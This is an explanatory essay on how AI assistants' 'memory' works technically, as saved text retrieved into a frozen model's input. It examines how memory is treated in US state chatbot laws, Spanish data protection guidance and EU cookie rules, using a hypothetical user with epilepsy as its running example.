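# What Should Count as Memory in an AI System: Definitions for Safety and Privacy Rules

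## What happens when an AI system "remembers" something?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. People usually say such an assistant has a memory when something a person typed in one conversation affects a later one. For example, someone who mentions a gluten allergy in March might get gluten-free recipes in June without asking for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make these assistants, all offer features like this called "memory", and lawmakers have begun to use the same word in privacy and safety rules.

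When an AI system "remembers" something, the application around the model has almost always saved some text and later put it back into the model's input. The model itself has usually not absorbed anything, as the word suggests. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes between what a model learned in training, what it has access to during the current interaction, and what the application retains for future use. Retained text usually sits in a database, where a company can find one person's entries and correct or delete them. This is harder to do with what a model learned in training.

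### Why the model does not change

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next piece, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The developer then freezes the numbers and copies them onto the machines that serve the public.

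To answer a user, an AI system only has to make predictions. It runs the input through its parameters and produces text without changing them. A company normally wouldn't want them to change during use, because everyone on the same version of an assistant shares the same parameters, so a change caused by one person's remark would alter the answers strangers get. Loomba and Leong call it a misconception that a system learns directly from each user's messages.

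Chats can reach the parameters by a slower route. OpenAI's current help article, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) provides for similar use of saved Gemini activity. This material goes into a separate training run that produces a new version of the model for everyone, so it cannot explain how an assistant uses on Friday what one person typed on Monday.

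### Why even one conversation depends on sending text again

Suppose a user named Ana types on Monday, "I take medicine for epilepsy. Can I take a hay fever tablet with it?" After the assistant answers, she asks, "Does it matter what time of day?", which makes no sense alone. The model's parameters have not changed since her first message, and it has no trace of the first exchange. So the application sends the first message, the first answer and the new question together as one input. Loomba and Leong describe this as handing the model its notes again and again, and they mention AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person cannot form new memories.

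A model's context window is the text it receives as input for one answer. The window has a maximum size and fills quickly, because the whole earlier conversation is sent again with each new message. If every exchange runs to 300 words, the fiftieth question is preceded by almost 15,000 words. Applications therefore often replace older parts of a long conversation with a summary. A bigger window is only a partial solution. Loomba and Leong cite research in which models overlooked information in the middle of long inputs and did worse as the input grew.

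On Friday Ana opens a new conversation and asks for help applying for a job as a delivery driver. This starts a new session, meaning one continuous conversation or task run, with its start and end set by the product. The application no longer automatically sends Monday's exchange to the model. Google's controls also separate the current session from past ones. Users can turn off Personal Intelligence, Gemini's personalisation feature, for a single chat. Gemini then stops drawing on past chats, but Google notes that it can still use earlier parts of the same chat as context.

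The line between memory and conversation history depends on a product decision, and the result can be odd. If Ana had reopened Monday's conversation on Friday and typed her request there, the model would have received the epilepsy remark as ordinary conversation history, with no memory feature involved.

### Writing, storing, selecting, inserting

For Monday's remark to reach a new conversation on Friday, software has to do four things. It must write something down, store it, select it on Friday from everything else in the store, and insert it into the model's input. A little notation keeps these apart. Let *S* be the memory store, meaning any record kept outside the model from which later input to the model can come. Let *x* be the input from the current session (the new message plus whatever earlier conversation the application sends with it), and let *y* be the answer. Then each turn looks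 like this:

- read: *c* = R(*S*, *x*)
- answer: *y* = M(*x*, *c*)
- write: *S′* = W(*S*, *x*, *y*)

The read step R covers both selecting and inserting. It takes the store and the current input and returns *c*, the extra text that the model M receives. The write step W takes the old store and the latest exchange and returns an updated store *S′*. M has no prime because the model does not change.

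Suppose Ana's store is empty on Monday morning. Writing *S₀* for the empty store and putting the steps together, Friday's answer is

*y*(Fri) = M( *x*(Fri), R( W(*S₀*, *x*(Mon), *y*(Mon)), *x*(Fri) ) ).

In this expression, Monday's words appear only inside W, which is itself inside R. If W leaves out the epilepsy remark, no later step can recover it. If W keeps the remark but R does not retrieve it on Friday, it stays in storage and does not affect the answer. We can test the effect of *c* by running Friday's request twice, once with the real *c* and once with *c* empty, and checking whether the answers differ more than they would between two identical runs.

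Researchers who build such systems divide the work similarly. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the Mila institute in Quebec and Mozilla, defines an agent memory system as the layer through which an agent retains, recalls, consolidates and deletes information across sessions. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, often with other software.) Recall is R. The other three are kinds of W, because retaining adds to the store, consolidating rewrites what is there, and deleting removes it. W can therefore run when nobody is typing. It also has to handle changes in the world. Loomba and Leong imagine a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. The system should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi and perhaps keep the fact that the user once lived there.

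The simplest way to select is not to: the application inserts the same short text into every new conversation. That works while the store is small. For a larger one, many systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding *v* for each stored item and an embedding *u* for the new message, then scores each pair, commonly by

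similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which comes out near 1 when the two lists point the same way. It inserts the few items with the highest scores. Searching a collection for relevant passages and adding them to the input before the model answers goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### The forms Ana's remark may take

W can turn one sentence into several different records, and a single product may keep more than one. In Ana's case, the records might look like this.

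| Form | What it might contain after Monday |
|---|---|
| Raw chat | Ana's question and the full answer, word for word |
| Log entry | "Mon 09:14, account 4471, one request, topic: health" |
| Saved note | "Takes medicine for epilepsy." |
| Embedding | 0.12, −0.48, 0.07 and so on, for hundreds of numbers or more |
| Summary | "Has a long-term health condition and hay fever." |
| Inference | "May be unfit to drive." |

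Only the raw chat shows why she raised the subject. The saved note omits the hay fever tablet and records a passing question as a lasting fact about her. The summary omits the word "epilepsy" but still reveals that she is ill. A person who opened the embedding would see only numbers, but a search that uses them can retrieve the text they represent. The log entry exists for engineers or auditors, and it belongs to *S* only if it can supply later input to the model.

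The inference differs from the rest because Ana never said it. Many countries let people with well-controlled epilepsy drive, and she may have gone years without a seizure. Loomba and Leong describe a milder case of the same error, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user is no longer allergic. Once saved, that conclusion shapes later recommendations.

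A similarity search could make matters worse for Ana. Her Friday message is about driving for a living, and so is the guess that she "may be unfit to drive". The stored note about epilepsy medicine has little in common with the message on the surface, so the guess may well score higher than the fact it was based on.

The system can also make the inference without anyone having stored it. Suppose the store holds only the saved note, R selects it on Friday, and the model, with the note and the job request in its input, produces a warning about driving. The conclusion then arises in M. It enters the store only if W saves it from Friday's exchange, in which case the next session starts with it as a recorded fact.

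### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do

All three assistants can now write to the store without the user asking. Claude's software saves separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The older version, which some business customers still have, produces one summary of a user's chats, updates it every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project. ChatGPT has moved the opposite way, from a list of individual saved memories to a broader summary that the software updates continually, though users can switch back to the list where that option is available. Gemini refers to the user's saved chats and generates what Google calls personalised insights from them.

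An assistant's memory records are new text, separate from the messages they are based on. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats and finding the fact in English in its memory summary, the page where users can read and edit what the assistant has stored about them. Google's *Make the switch* invites people to ask another assistant to summarise their preferences and paste the result into Gemini. Memory that can be copied and pasted between rival companies' assistants is stored outside the model.

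Each product would handle Ana's remark differently. By default, Claude does not save topics about health, religion, politics and similar matters. The first time it declines to save one, the user sees a notice with the option to allow them. Anthropic's announcement of this design, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives a gluten allergy as its example of why someone might opt in. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. In the version of ChatGPT that it sells to healthcare organisations, OpenAI keeps the continually updated memory off by default and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using that feature. Google states that Gemini, with Memory on, may use sensitive information from chats to personalise answers, and Ellis lists health among the subjects that a summary can cover.

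Claude's default rule against saving health topics protects Ana less than it first appears to, because it applies only to what the software saves as memory. Anthropic also offers a search over past chats, which is on by default for paying users and covers all conversations outside projects. If Ana has a paid plan and asks on Friday to pick up what she discussed earlier in the week, the search can return Monday's transcript, including her mention of epilepsy. For Ana, the store therefore includes both saved memories and past chats.

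Current versions read memory selectively. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may also use the selected details in the wording of a web search. Google says Gemini similarly determines whether past chats, instructions or connected apps could help with an answer. Neither company's description defines "relevant" or "helpful" more closely, and what happens to Ana on Friday depends on those definitions. A system could reasonably rate an epilepsy note as highly relevant to a driving job, or just as reasonably treat it as irrelevant to the application.

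Users can see part of this step. Claude's searches of past chats appear in the conversation as tool calls, with links to the original chats. ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. OpenAI also says the memory summary can omit details that ChatGPT can still use. If Ana checked her summary on Thursday and found no mention of epilepsy, ChatGPT might still use that detail in Friday's answer.

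Most of the settings that users meet act on one step and leave the others running.

| Control | Writing | Store | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | continues | original source stays | less frequent for that item |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat | stops for that chat | unchanged | user chooses before starting |
| ChatGPT: locked chat | new messages do not personalise regular chats | unchanged | continues |
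| Claude: pause memory | stops | unchanged | stops |
| Claude: reset memory | starts afresh if turned on again | emptied | nothing left to read |
| Gemini: Personal Intelligence off for one chat | continues | unchanged | stops, except within that chat |

Gemini's personalisation setting may surprise people most. If a user turns it off before raising something private, Gemini does not use past chats in the current one, but it can still use the current chat to personalise later ones. To prevent this, Google offers temporary chats, which it keeps for 72 hours.

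Deletion is more complicated because the copies are separate. Anthropic's older summary dropped material from deleted conversations. In the current version, deleting a conversation leaves the memory entries that came from it, and the user has to delete those one by one. OpenAI likewise advises deleting both the saved memory and the chat where the information first came up, along with any copies in files or connected apps, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. To remove a fact that Gemini found in a connected app such as Gmail, the user has to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app, since either step alone can leave the fact accessible to Gemini.

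Ellis also tried removing the two cats from Gemini's memory. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats there were, but it had a record that its user had changed something about cats. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that users can check a history of changes to their memory. Such a record is harmless when it concerns cats, but a record that someone had removed an item about epilepsy would disclose much of what the removal was meant to hide.

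### Two jobs for one word

The word "memory" can serve either of two purposes in a rule. One is to decide which products the rule covers. A legislature worried about chatbots that people grow attached to over months might want to cover only those that carry information from one session to another. In the notation above, a product would be covered if it has at least one working path from W through *S* to R across a session boundary. This can be checked without opening Ana's records.

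The other job is to decide which records a company must show Ana, correct when they are wrong, or delete when she asks. Someone has to decide this for each stored item, so agreeing that the product "has memory" helps very little. The saved note is an easy case, but people will argue about the embedding, the log entry and the guess about her fitness to drive.

European law already has a term for much of this second job: personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The main duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. Every row in the table of Ana's records relates to her and is linked to her account, so each is personal data whether or not anybody calls it memory. The controller will usually be the company that runs the assistant, or an employer or public body that uses one for its own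 purposes. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which Spain's data protection authority wrote for controllers and the processors who handle data on their behalf, treats memory as a separate subject and includes strict retention periods and separate compartments among the possible safeguards.

Turning memory off separates the two jobs. If Ana does this, ChatGPT stops personalising her answers, apart from limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations, and it handles Friday's request as it would a stranger's. Monday's chat, which mentions the epilepsy, stays in her history, and ChatGPT may create new remembered information from it if she turns memory on again. While memory is off, a rule based on what a product can do still applies to the assistant, but a rule based on what it does for Ana might not.

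## How do laws and regulators describe memory now?

Most of the new legal wording comes from American states, which have been passing laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists signed chatbot laws in 15 states as of late August, and New York and California have each added another since. New York's two laws on companion chatbots refer to "prior interactions" and "any previous user session" but never use the word "memory". What a company may do with Ana's remark about epilepsy will depend on those phrases.

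### Deciding which products a law covers

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It applies to an "AI companion", which the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) describes as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. The system must retain information on prior interactions or user sessions, and on the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged. It must also ask emotional questions that go beyond answering the user and keep up a dialogue about matters personal to that user. The definition joins these three conditions with "and", so a system that meets only two falls outside the law.

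The law's condition covers retaining data for a particular purpose, here personalisation. A company that keeps Ana's chats only in a security log, which the assistant never reads, does not retain them to personalise anything. The condition is met only when data follows the whole path from W through *S* to R.

An operator can avoid the definition by dropping any one of its conditions. For example, the law would probably not cover an app that asks a user how she feels and discusses her divorce with her for six hours, if the app erases its store at the end of every session. This is uncertain because the law defines neither "interaction" nor "user session". If every exchange of messages counts as an interaction, all chatbots retain information on prior interactions, since the application resends the earlier conversation with each message. The retention condition would then exclude almost nothing,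 so it distinguishes between products only if it refers to information kept from one session to the next.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot, without mentioning stored information, as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that follows privacy law, points out in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that this makes California's definition slightly broader than New York's.

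A relationship across several conversations usually needs some memory on the software's side. But the user remembers too, and someone who talks every night to a character with a fixed name and temperament could become attached to it without noticing or minding that it recalls nothing about them. It is unclear whether such a product can "sustain a relationship." California's test also concerns what the chatbot can do, so the result is the same if Ana switches memory off.

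Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same phrase about multiple interactions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It leaves out California's condition about social needs. In February, Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, grouped an earlier version of the bill with those that followed New York's model, in which retained information is part of the test. They also found a set of bills, modelled on the federal GUARD Act proposal, whose coverage depends on whether the developer designed or marketed the product to simulate a relationship, so those bills can cover a chatbot with no memory.

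*Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, overgeneralises when it describes enacted laws as generally defining companions partly by their remembering prior interactions. Its list includes California and Washington, whose definitions contain no such element. MultiState was more cautious in *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, which describes uncertainty over whether the Oregon and Washington laws cover systems that retain user information and personalise their responses. Courts may have to settle that question. Private individuals can sue under the California, Oregon and Washington laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026).

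### New York's twelve-hour rule

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law, which treats memory differently. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Retaining information is no longer part of the test for coverage. The law instead lists it among twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors, alongside flattery and claims to be human.

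The clause on memory bars a system from using information about a user's mental or physical health or well-being, "or matters personal to the user", if the system acquired it from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Take one such piece of information, *i*. Let *tᵢ* be the time the user disclosed it and *sᵢ* the session in which that happened, and let *t* and *s* be the present time and session. The system may use *i* only if

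*sᵢ* = *s* and *t* − *tᵢ* ≤ 12 hours.

Both parts have to hold. Like the 2025 law, this law doesn't define "user session," although the attorney general has the power to issue regulations that could define it. Suppose the law is in force and Ana, a 16-year-old who lives in New York, mentions her epilepsy medicine at 9:14 on Monday morning.

| What Ana does next | Time since the remark | May the assistant use it? |
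|---|---|---|
| Asks a follow-up question at 9:20 | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Opens a new chat at 9:30 | 16 minutes | Depends on what "session" means |
| Closes the app, then returns to the same chat at 20:00 | Nearly 11 hours | Depends on what "session" means |
| Returns to the same chat at 22:00 | Nearly 13 hours | No |
| Opens a new chat on Friday | Four days | No |

The missing definition therefore matters only during the first twelve hours. After that, the time limit applies however the company counts sessions, so a company cannot avoid the rule by treating a user's whole history as one session. The time limit also covers the case from the previous section, in which Ana reopened Monday's conversation on Friday. Her old message would still be on her screen, but the assistant could not use it. The application would have to remove the message from the history it sends to the model, or refuse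 to continue old chats for minors.

That is harder than it sounds, because the software must recognise which messages concern health or personal matters and keep the time of each one. Summaries add to the difficulty by mixing old remarks with new ones. If an application summarises a long conversation at 20:00, the summary may combine something Ana wrote at 9:14 with something from 19:30, and by 21:15 only part of it is usable. For minors, an operator might find it simpler to start every session with an empty *c* and cut the history off after twelve hours.

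#### Use or storage

The clause restricts "use" and does not require a company to delete Monday's chat or the note "Takes medicine for epilepsy". Some accounts describe the law as a limit on storage. At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026) comes closer to the text, describing a bar on pulling up a child's private details from past chats.

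The law's deletion duties concern other data. Operators must immediately delete the data they collect to check someone's age. If a company breaks the law, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data, and to pay civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A company that stores Ana's health remarks but doesn't use them would comply with the memory clause. Once she turns 18 and the company has established her age by an accepted method, it could immediately start using two years of those remarks.

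"Use" is undefined. If inserting the note into the model's input counts as use, an inspector can check compliance by reading the input. If the note has to change the answer, the inspector needs to compare answers with and without it, as described earlier. The clause applies only during an interaction between the user and the system. Software that condenses Ana's chats into a profile overnight would not clearly breach it, but drawing on that profile the next day would.

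The inference "May be unfit to drive" is a harder case. It concerns Ana's health, but she never said it, and the clause covers information "acquired from the user". A company could argue that the guess was its own. The clause does not settle the point, but I think most lawyers would agree that software which uses a conclusion drawn from her remark is using the remark.

The clause has no exception for safety, and neither Ana nor a parent can consent to wider use. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that he has been thinking about suicide, and on Friday mentions giving away his belongings. Read literally, the law prevents the chatbot from connecting the two. A separate monitoring system might fall outside the clause if it doesn't count as a design feature of the chatbot, but the drafters didn't specify whether it does.

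### Who has to follow the New York rule

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to both the signed text and Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, set the start date at 180 days after signing, which would have fallen in late April.

The early version also placed the memory clause under a heading about simulating companionship. The final law lists the clause separately, so it applies even to assistants that don't simulate companionship.

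The Business Council of New York State, which lobbies for employers, objected to an earlier version of the bill in its memorandum *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). It argued that the definition was broad enough to cover tutoring and homework tools, language-learning apps, office software, coding assistants and shopping assistants. It called the twelve-hour limit "arbitrary" and warned that the limit would impair account preferences, accessibility features and continuity in customer service. It also complained that the bill had no exemption for education.

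The enacted law adds an exemption, absent from the January version, for systems offered solely for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. This exemption, and now the customer service exemption too, applies only if the system "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A general assistant such as ChatGPT will answer questions on almost anything, so it cannot qualify, however many people use it for office work. Its operator would have a much better argument under the 2025 law, which exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for such purposes and has no condition about other topics.

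It is still unclear whether the law applies to AI tutors. A maths tutor that cannot discuss anything else might count as research assistance, but the law still does not mention education. The January bill exempted internal systems used by state and local government agencies, but the final exemption covers those of a "business entity", and a public school district is not clearly one.

How much the memory clause would hurt a tutor depends on what the tutor records. A record that Ana struggles with fractions is hardly health information, though someone could call it personal to her. A note that a student uses a screen reader is a preference, but it becomes health information if it adds that she uses one because she is losing her sight. The Business Council's point about accessibility has some force, since a company would have to keep the setting and drop the reason.

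The rule will also affect some adults. An operator may provide the listed features only to users who are not known minors and whose status it has checked by an accepted method. Until the operator makes that check, a 30-year-old in New York gets the same restricted memory as a 16-year-old.

### California's definition of persistent memory

California signed its own children's law seven weeks earlier, on 10 September. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. The law applies to companion chatbots as SB 243 defines them. According to the text reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy in *SB 1119* (2026), "persistent conversational memory" means a chatbot's "incorporation of prior conversations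 for use in future conversations".

This wording applies when a system takes information from an old conversation for use in a new one, whether the information is stored as a note, an embedding or a summary. The law excludes information necessary to ensure the child's safety, identify the user, enable user preferences or maintain device settings. The exclusion for preferences could be broad, because a system could store "prefers gluten-free recipes" instead of "has coeliac disease" and make the same dinner suggestions.

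*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes an earlier version of the bill with a broader definition, which covered the use of "information or analysis" from prior conversations, user inputs and interaction logs. That definition would clearly have covered the guess about Ana's driving. The same version had an "ephemeral mode", switched on for children unless a parent agreed to persistent memory, in which the operator had to permanently delete conversations within 48 hours. The final law has neither the broader wording nor the 48-hour rule. When children seriously harm themselves or are at risk of doing so, it requires operators to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years.

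From 1 July 2027, operators must disable persistent memory by default for children, and only a parent can change that setting. The law is looser for users aged 16 and 17, for whom a stored conversation that the user can choose to continue does not count as persistent memory, as long as the company does not build a durable profile from it. Operators may apparently also turn memory on by default for this age group if they have effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the system from recalling or extending conversations on high-risk topics.

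| Event | New York, Ana aged 16 | California, Ana aged 16 | California, Ana aged 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company keeps Monday's chat | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ana reopens that chat on Friday | May not use the epilepsy remark | Allowed without a durable profile | Probably needs a parent to turn memory on |
| A new chat draws on the saved note | Barred | Allowed with guardrails | Needs a parent to turn memory on |
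| Assistant uses an old remark to keep her safe | No exception | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |

The California columns assume that the assistant counts as a companion chatbot, which its operator may dispute. New York's law covers nearly every chatbot, which avoids that dispute, but it relies on a short clause with several undefined words. California's law describes memory more clearly, though it is less certain which products it covers.

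### The Spanish regulator's categories

The AEPD's guidance for organisations that use AI agents offers a vocabulary that a council or company can use to find out what information its agent holds and why. The guidance does not cover private use at home or create new legal duties.

AEPD first divides memory into two kinds by function. Working memory lets the agent do its job. Management memory lets people supervise the agent, and consists of logs from the system, its components and the services it contacts. AEPD's working memory can last for years, which can mislead readers who know the term from psychology, where it means what a person holds in mind for a few seconds.

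Within working memory, the short-term kind covers earlier exchanges in one run of the agent, and the long-term kind carries information between conversations or sessions. AEPD sorts long-term memory further:

- Semantic memory holds facts and concepts, including a profile of the user that the system keeps up to date.
- Episodic memory holds past events or actions, which the agent can use as examples of how to do a task properly.
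- Procedural memory holds the rules for doing a task, which an agent may revise after reviewing its own work.

Suppose a city uses an agent to handle applications for disabled parking permits, and Ana Ruiz applies. "Ana Ruiz has epilepsy" would be semantic memory. A record of how the agent dealt with a missing medical certificate last month would be episodic memory. Procedural memory might contain a rule the agent wrote for itself, such as "ask for a doctor's letter before opening the case". All three can contain personal data, but it is easy to overlook in procedural memory. If the agent wrote its rule after dealing with one difficult applicant, details about that person could remain in an instruction it now applies to everyone else.

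AEPD also classifies memory by its intended scope. Some information serves the whole organisation, such as the city's opening hours. Some belongs to one process, such as the permit scheme's list of acceptable documents. Some belongs to a single case, such as Ana's medical certificate. The last category is memory about the user, who in an office is often the employee operating the agent. A note that a caseworker prefers short letters is user memory, even though the letters are about Ana. When someone uses ChatGPT at home, the user and the person described are usually the same, so consumer rules rarely need to distinguish them.

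An organisation can put everything in one store and let the agent choose what to use, or it can divide the store by process, case and user. AEPD describes these as two extremes with compromises between them. If Ana later applies for a job with the city, an agent with a single store could find her medical certificate while reading her application. With separate stores, R could not find it. AEPD's own example is that a password someone provided for one purpose should not be available when a different task calls for a password.

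AEPD's scheme is better for locating records than for drawing a legal boundary. It counts earlier messages in a single run as memory, so a law that banned "memory" in this sense would ban ordinary conversation with an AI system. It also counts logs, which AEPD also calls "shadow memory". The classification does not determine anyone's rights, because AEPD expects organisations to design for access, correction, erasure and objection wherever the system's memory contains personal data, including in logs and working memory.

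### Memory on the user's own device

The European rules that led to cookie banners may already regulate one form of memory, information stored on a user's device. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device and reads on a later visit. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information stored there. The main exception is for storage or access that is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested.

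Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Memory as cookies?*, argue that this rule covers AI memory kept on a phone or computer. Their examples are agents such as OpenClaw, which writes its memory to the computer's disk, and new smartphones with a built-in agent that records the owner's instructions by default. European and British data protection authorities have already confirmed that the rule also covers technologies other than cookies if they meet its criteria. Zhang and Zhu identify three criteria and think AI memory of this kind easily meets them all, because it contains information, it is on the user's device, and the software both stores and reads it.

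Saved notes and embeddings both meet the criterion about information. The criterion about the device excludes much of what people now call AI memory, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their records of Ana mainly on company servers, and Article 5(3) does not cover a note in a company's own database. If Ana's phone held a copy of the same note, the rule would cover that copy.

Zhang and Zhu require both storing and reading, whereas either one is enough under the Directive. The difficulty is identifying who stores or reads the information. When an agent on Ana's laptop sends its memory file to a company's model in the cloud, the company gains access to information on her device, and the argument works well. If she installs free software that runs a model entirely on her laptop and sends nothing out, it is difficult to name the party that should ask for her consent, because she would be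 storing her own notes on her own machine.

Even where the rule applies, the exception may remove the need for consent. If Ana types "remember that I take epilepsy medicine", storing the note is the service she requested. The case for the exception is weaker for remarks her phone saves by default, and weaker still for its guess that she may be unfit to drive. Storing any of this to choose advertisements would need consent. Memory does serve the same purposes as cookies, such as recognising users and personalising a service, as Zhang and Zhu add, but whether a cookie needs consent depends on its purpose. A cookie that keeps a shopping basket full is exempt, while one that tracks people for advertising is not. The need for consent would therefore differ between items in the same memory file.

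Zhang and Zhu are themselves uneasy about the result. They cite research that counted 22 separate legal requirements for a valid cookie consent banner, and they fear that extending these rules to AI would push companies towards the cloud. The worry is reasonable, because a note on Ana's phone, which she controls, could need a consent prompt under Article 5(3), while the same note on a company's server would not. General data protection law applies to the company in both cases, so the extra burden falls on storing the note on her phone, which may expose her less.

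The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would loosen the device rules. Its draft Article 88a has exceptions for services the user explicitly requested and for aggregated audience measurement that a controller carries out solely for its own use. Zhang and Zhu suggest adding a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law, to support applying both exceptions to agent memory. The exception for requested services fits some agent memory, but the one for audience measurement fits none, because audience measurement produces totals about many people and an assistant's memory is useful only if it concerns one person. A recital could help courts decide which memories a user has "explicitly requested", but a phone that saves everything by default would still have much the same problem.

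## Is looking up documents a form of memory?

An assistant that finds Ana's old remark about epilepsy may run on the same software as a chatbot that answers questions on a washing machine manufacturer's website. Both can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection, such as past chats or product manuals, before the model answers. Most people would say that the assistant remembers Ana, but hardly anyone would say that the chatbot remembers the manual. A rule about memory has to separate these cases, and the code is of little use for that.

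### How the search works

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens in advance, and the other two stages run each time someone asks a question. The steps are:

1. Split each document into short passages, called chunks, *d₁* to *dₙ*.
2. Run each chunk *dᵢ* through an embedding model to get its embedding *vᵢ*, and store the two together.
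3. When a question arrives, run it through the same model to get its embedding *u*.
4. Score every chunk with the similarity formula given earlier, known as cosine similarity, (*u* · *vᵢ*) / (|*u*| |*vᵢ*|), and sort the chunks from highest to lowest.
5. Insert the top *k* chunks into the language model's input along with the question, and let the model answer.

DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, warns that splitting text after a fixed number of characters can destroy connections in meaning. A bad cut could, for example, separate a rule from its exception.

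Suppose Ana asks, "Can I drive a delivery van?", and the collection is a public manual about driving licences. Three-number embeddings are enough to show the arithmetic. The question's embedding is *u* = (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Each passage below has an embedding of length 7, so the bottom of the fraction is always 3 × 7 = 21.

| Passage | Embedding | *u* · *v* | Similarity |
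|---|---|---|---|
| A. "A car licence covers small vans." | (3, 6, 2) | 6 + 12 + 2 = 20 | 0.95 |
| B. "Report any condition that can cause blackouts." | (6, 2, 3) | 12 + 4 + 3 = 19 | 0.90 |
| C. "The licence office closes at noon on Fridays." | (2, −3, 6) | 4 − 6 + 6 = 4 | 0.19 |

With *k* = 2, the model receives A and B, so its answer to Ana can cover both the licence and the duty to report. With *k* = 1, it receives only A, and its answer may say that she can drive the van but leave out the duty to report. With *k* = 3, it also receives the office hours, because the basic algorithm returns *k* passages however poorly they match. Designers can exclude poor matches by setting a minimum score.

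This calculation doesn't depend on whom a passage is about. Suppose we replaced B with a line from one of Ana's old chats, in which she asked whether people with epilepsy may drive. If that line's embedding were also (6, 2, 3), it would score 0.90 and reach the model in the same way.

### One program, four collections

Imagine that four assistants run this program, each over a different collection, and Ana's question about the van reaches all of them.

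| Collection | Passage the search might return | Do conversations with the assistant add to it? | Is it about identifiable people? | Does the assistant search it unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public licensing manual | "Report any condition that can cause blackouts." | No | No | Usually |
| An insurer's case files | "A. Ruiz, claim 2291, seizure at work." | Only if the assistant files notes | Yes, customers | Depends on the design |
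| Ana's own email | "Your neurology appointment is on 3 May." | Only if the assistant sends or files messages | Yes, Ana and her correspondents | Depends on the design |
| Ana's past chats | "Can people with epilepsy drive?" | Yes | Yes, Ana and anyone she mentions | Depends on product and settings |

The third column decides whether anything can pass from one session to the next. If conversations never add to the collection, the write step W returns the store *S* unchanged, and Friday's answer is simply

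*y*(Fri) = M( *x*(Fri), R( *S*, *x*(Fri) ) ).

What Ana said on Monday no longer appears in the expression, so the assistant can search the licensing manual any number of times without carrying over any of it.

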